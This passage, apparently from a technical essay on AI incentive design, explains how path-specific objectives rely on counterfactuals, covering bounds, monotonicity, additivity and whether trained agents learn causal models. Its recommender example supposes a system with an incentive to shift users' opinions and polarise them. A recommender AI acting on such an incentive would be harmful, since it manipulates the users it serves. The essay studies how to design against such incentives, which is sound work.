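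State baselines and fixed-state baselines avoid the second version of $W$ in much the same way, by setting the delicate state without using the random events that later determine the reward. If the designer freezes the user's views at $Z=0$, the user clicks whenever they join, so the new post scores 0.5 under both rules. An experiment that sets views could check this score, but the score no longer describes what would have happened to this user under the default post. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations may be inaccurate, but all of them remove the path from the action to the delicate state in the agent's model.

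Another assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the new post may persuade some people to join but never puts off anyone who would have joined after the default. Since equal numbers join after either post, under this assumption the same people must join in both cases, and the effect is 0. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) discusses monotonicity for exercise and diabetes. No trial can measure the proportion of people whose diabetes depends on their exercise in a given direction, but a researcher who assumes that exercise causes diabetes in no one gets tighter limits on other quantities.

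Without any such assumption, the designer can still calculate bounds. If a proportion $p_0$ of users join after the default post and $p_1$ after the new one, then

$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; P(W_0 \neq W_1) \;\le\; \min(p_0 + p_1,\; 2 - p_0 - p_1).$$

The lower bound applies when the two groups of joiners overlap as much as possible, and the upper bound when they overlap as little as possible. The proportions determine how useful the bounds are.

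| Assumption | Half join after each post | 10% join after the default, 30% after the new post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Independent decisions | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| New post puts nobody off | 0 | 0.2 |

The bounds in the middle column rule out nothing, but those in the last column may be enough to choose an action. If another post is known to score 0.1, the new post is better under every assumption, but if the other post scores 0.3, the choice depends on who the joiners are. Raghavan and Bareinboim derived tighter bounds for one important kind of counterfactual by adding data from experiments like the recoloured video. In their simulations, the extra data narrowed the range but didn't reduce it to a single value.

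### Asking for a different effect

Designers can also choose paths that don't require the witness to take two values at once. Avin and colleagues proved that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. In the discussion group example, designers must therefore give the recommender credit for everything that follows from joining or for none of it. Full credit gives it an incentive to use the group to change opinions, while no credit leaves it no incentive to recommend a group that the user would enjoy.

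Recent medical statistics often makes a similar choice. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) measures the effect of a treatment through one intermediate variable while keeping the witness at the level it naturally takes under treatment, so the witness has only one value. The paper gives four ways to estimate this effect, using substitute measurements for unrecorded factors. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies an alternative that replaces the witness on some paths with a "twin", a separate draw from the same distribution. Researchers can estimate the resulting effects, but these describe a population with some values reshuffled and may not equal the effects the researchers wanted.

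### When effects simply add up

Avin and colleagues point out that the witness is not a problem in linear models. If clicks were a constant times membership plus a constant times opinion, the average number of clicks would depend only on average membership and average opinion, regardless of which users joined. In the discussion group example, it does matter which users join, because the effect of membership on clicks depends entirely on the user's views.

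*Counterfactual World Models* uses approximate additivity to make predictions about physical systems. In its main example, a boat picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it, and the question is where the same current would have taken the boat on another heading. Let $\mu(z,a)$ be an ordinary model's average prediction for action $a$ in state $z$. If the boat chose $a$ and ended up at $z'$, the estimate for a different heading $a'$ is

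$$z' + \mu(z, a') - \mu(z, a).$$

The observed position already includes the push from the current, so the model supplies only the average difference in position between the two headings. The estimate is exact if the current shifts the boat by the same amount whatever the boat's heading. Otherwise, the error is still small over short times if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, because each can change the other's effect only by first moving the boat.

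In four simulated physical systems, the predictions explained 38–46 percent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96 percent with it. The correction also helped find an action that would have reached the goal after a failed attempt. It succeeded in 35–69 percent of cases, compared with 14–23 percent for a planner that had access to the exact simulator but no information about what had happened. The method can fail when objects collide or when the hidden disturbance multiplies the action, as when a worn motor delivers only part of its intended power.

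A recommender could use the same formula to estimate the opinions a user would have had under default posts, by subtracting the average change that its posts cause. This would work if the posts moved everyone's opinions by about the same amount. But if they pushed half the users to the left and half to the right, depending on something the site can't observe, the average change would be zero and the formula would show no change for any user. It would therefore miss the polarisation, which is one of the effects that designers most want to exclude.

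Additivity also fails for the user in the earlier table of clicks. If effects were additive, the other three entries would imply that political posts get $5 + 9 - 2 = 12$ clicks with mild opinions, but the true number is 4. Ordinary data can sometimes reveal that additivity fails, but can't confirm that it holds. *Counterfactual World Models* gives an example in which the data show no sign of a problem, yet the correction makes the average squared error four times as large as it would be if the observed outcome were ignored.

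### What trained agents learn about causes

Richens and Everitt's theorem gives designers some hope of extracting a causal model of users from a capable agent, since such an agent may have had to learn one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes that an agent that can achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned how its actions change the state of the world, and that an algorithm can recover this knowledge from its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what agents must remember about their environment when they have to work out from experience which environment they are in.

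These results guarantee less knowledge than path-specific objectives require. According to Carey, Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that agents know what happens after interventions, but not that they know how one person's responses in two incompatible worlds are related. In the discussion group example, an agent could predict perfectly how many users would join, agree and click after anything it might do, without knowing whether the users who would join after one post are the same ones who would join after the other. No ordinary task would reward it for finding out. If the designers asked, it might answer, but its training would never have corrected a wrong answer.

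The 2025 paper also proves that an agent which looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how its actions change the state. Designers who use myopic training therefore have less reason to expect the agent to contain a usable causal model. But decoupled approval and MONA don't require such a model, because neither has to simulate a default action.

Measuring the strength of an instrumental control incentive has the same problem, because its definition also involves two incompatible worlds. Carey concludes that measuring it from realistic data will require either independence assumptions or new definitions that experiments can test.
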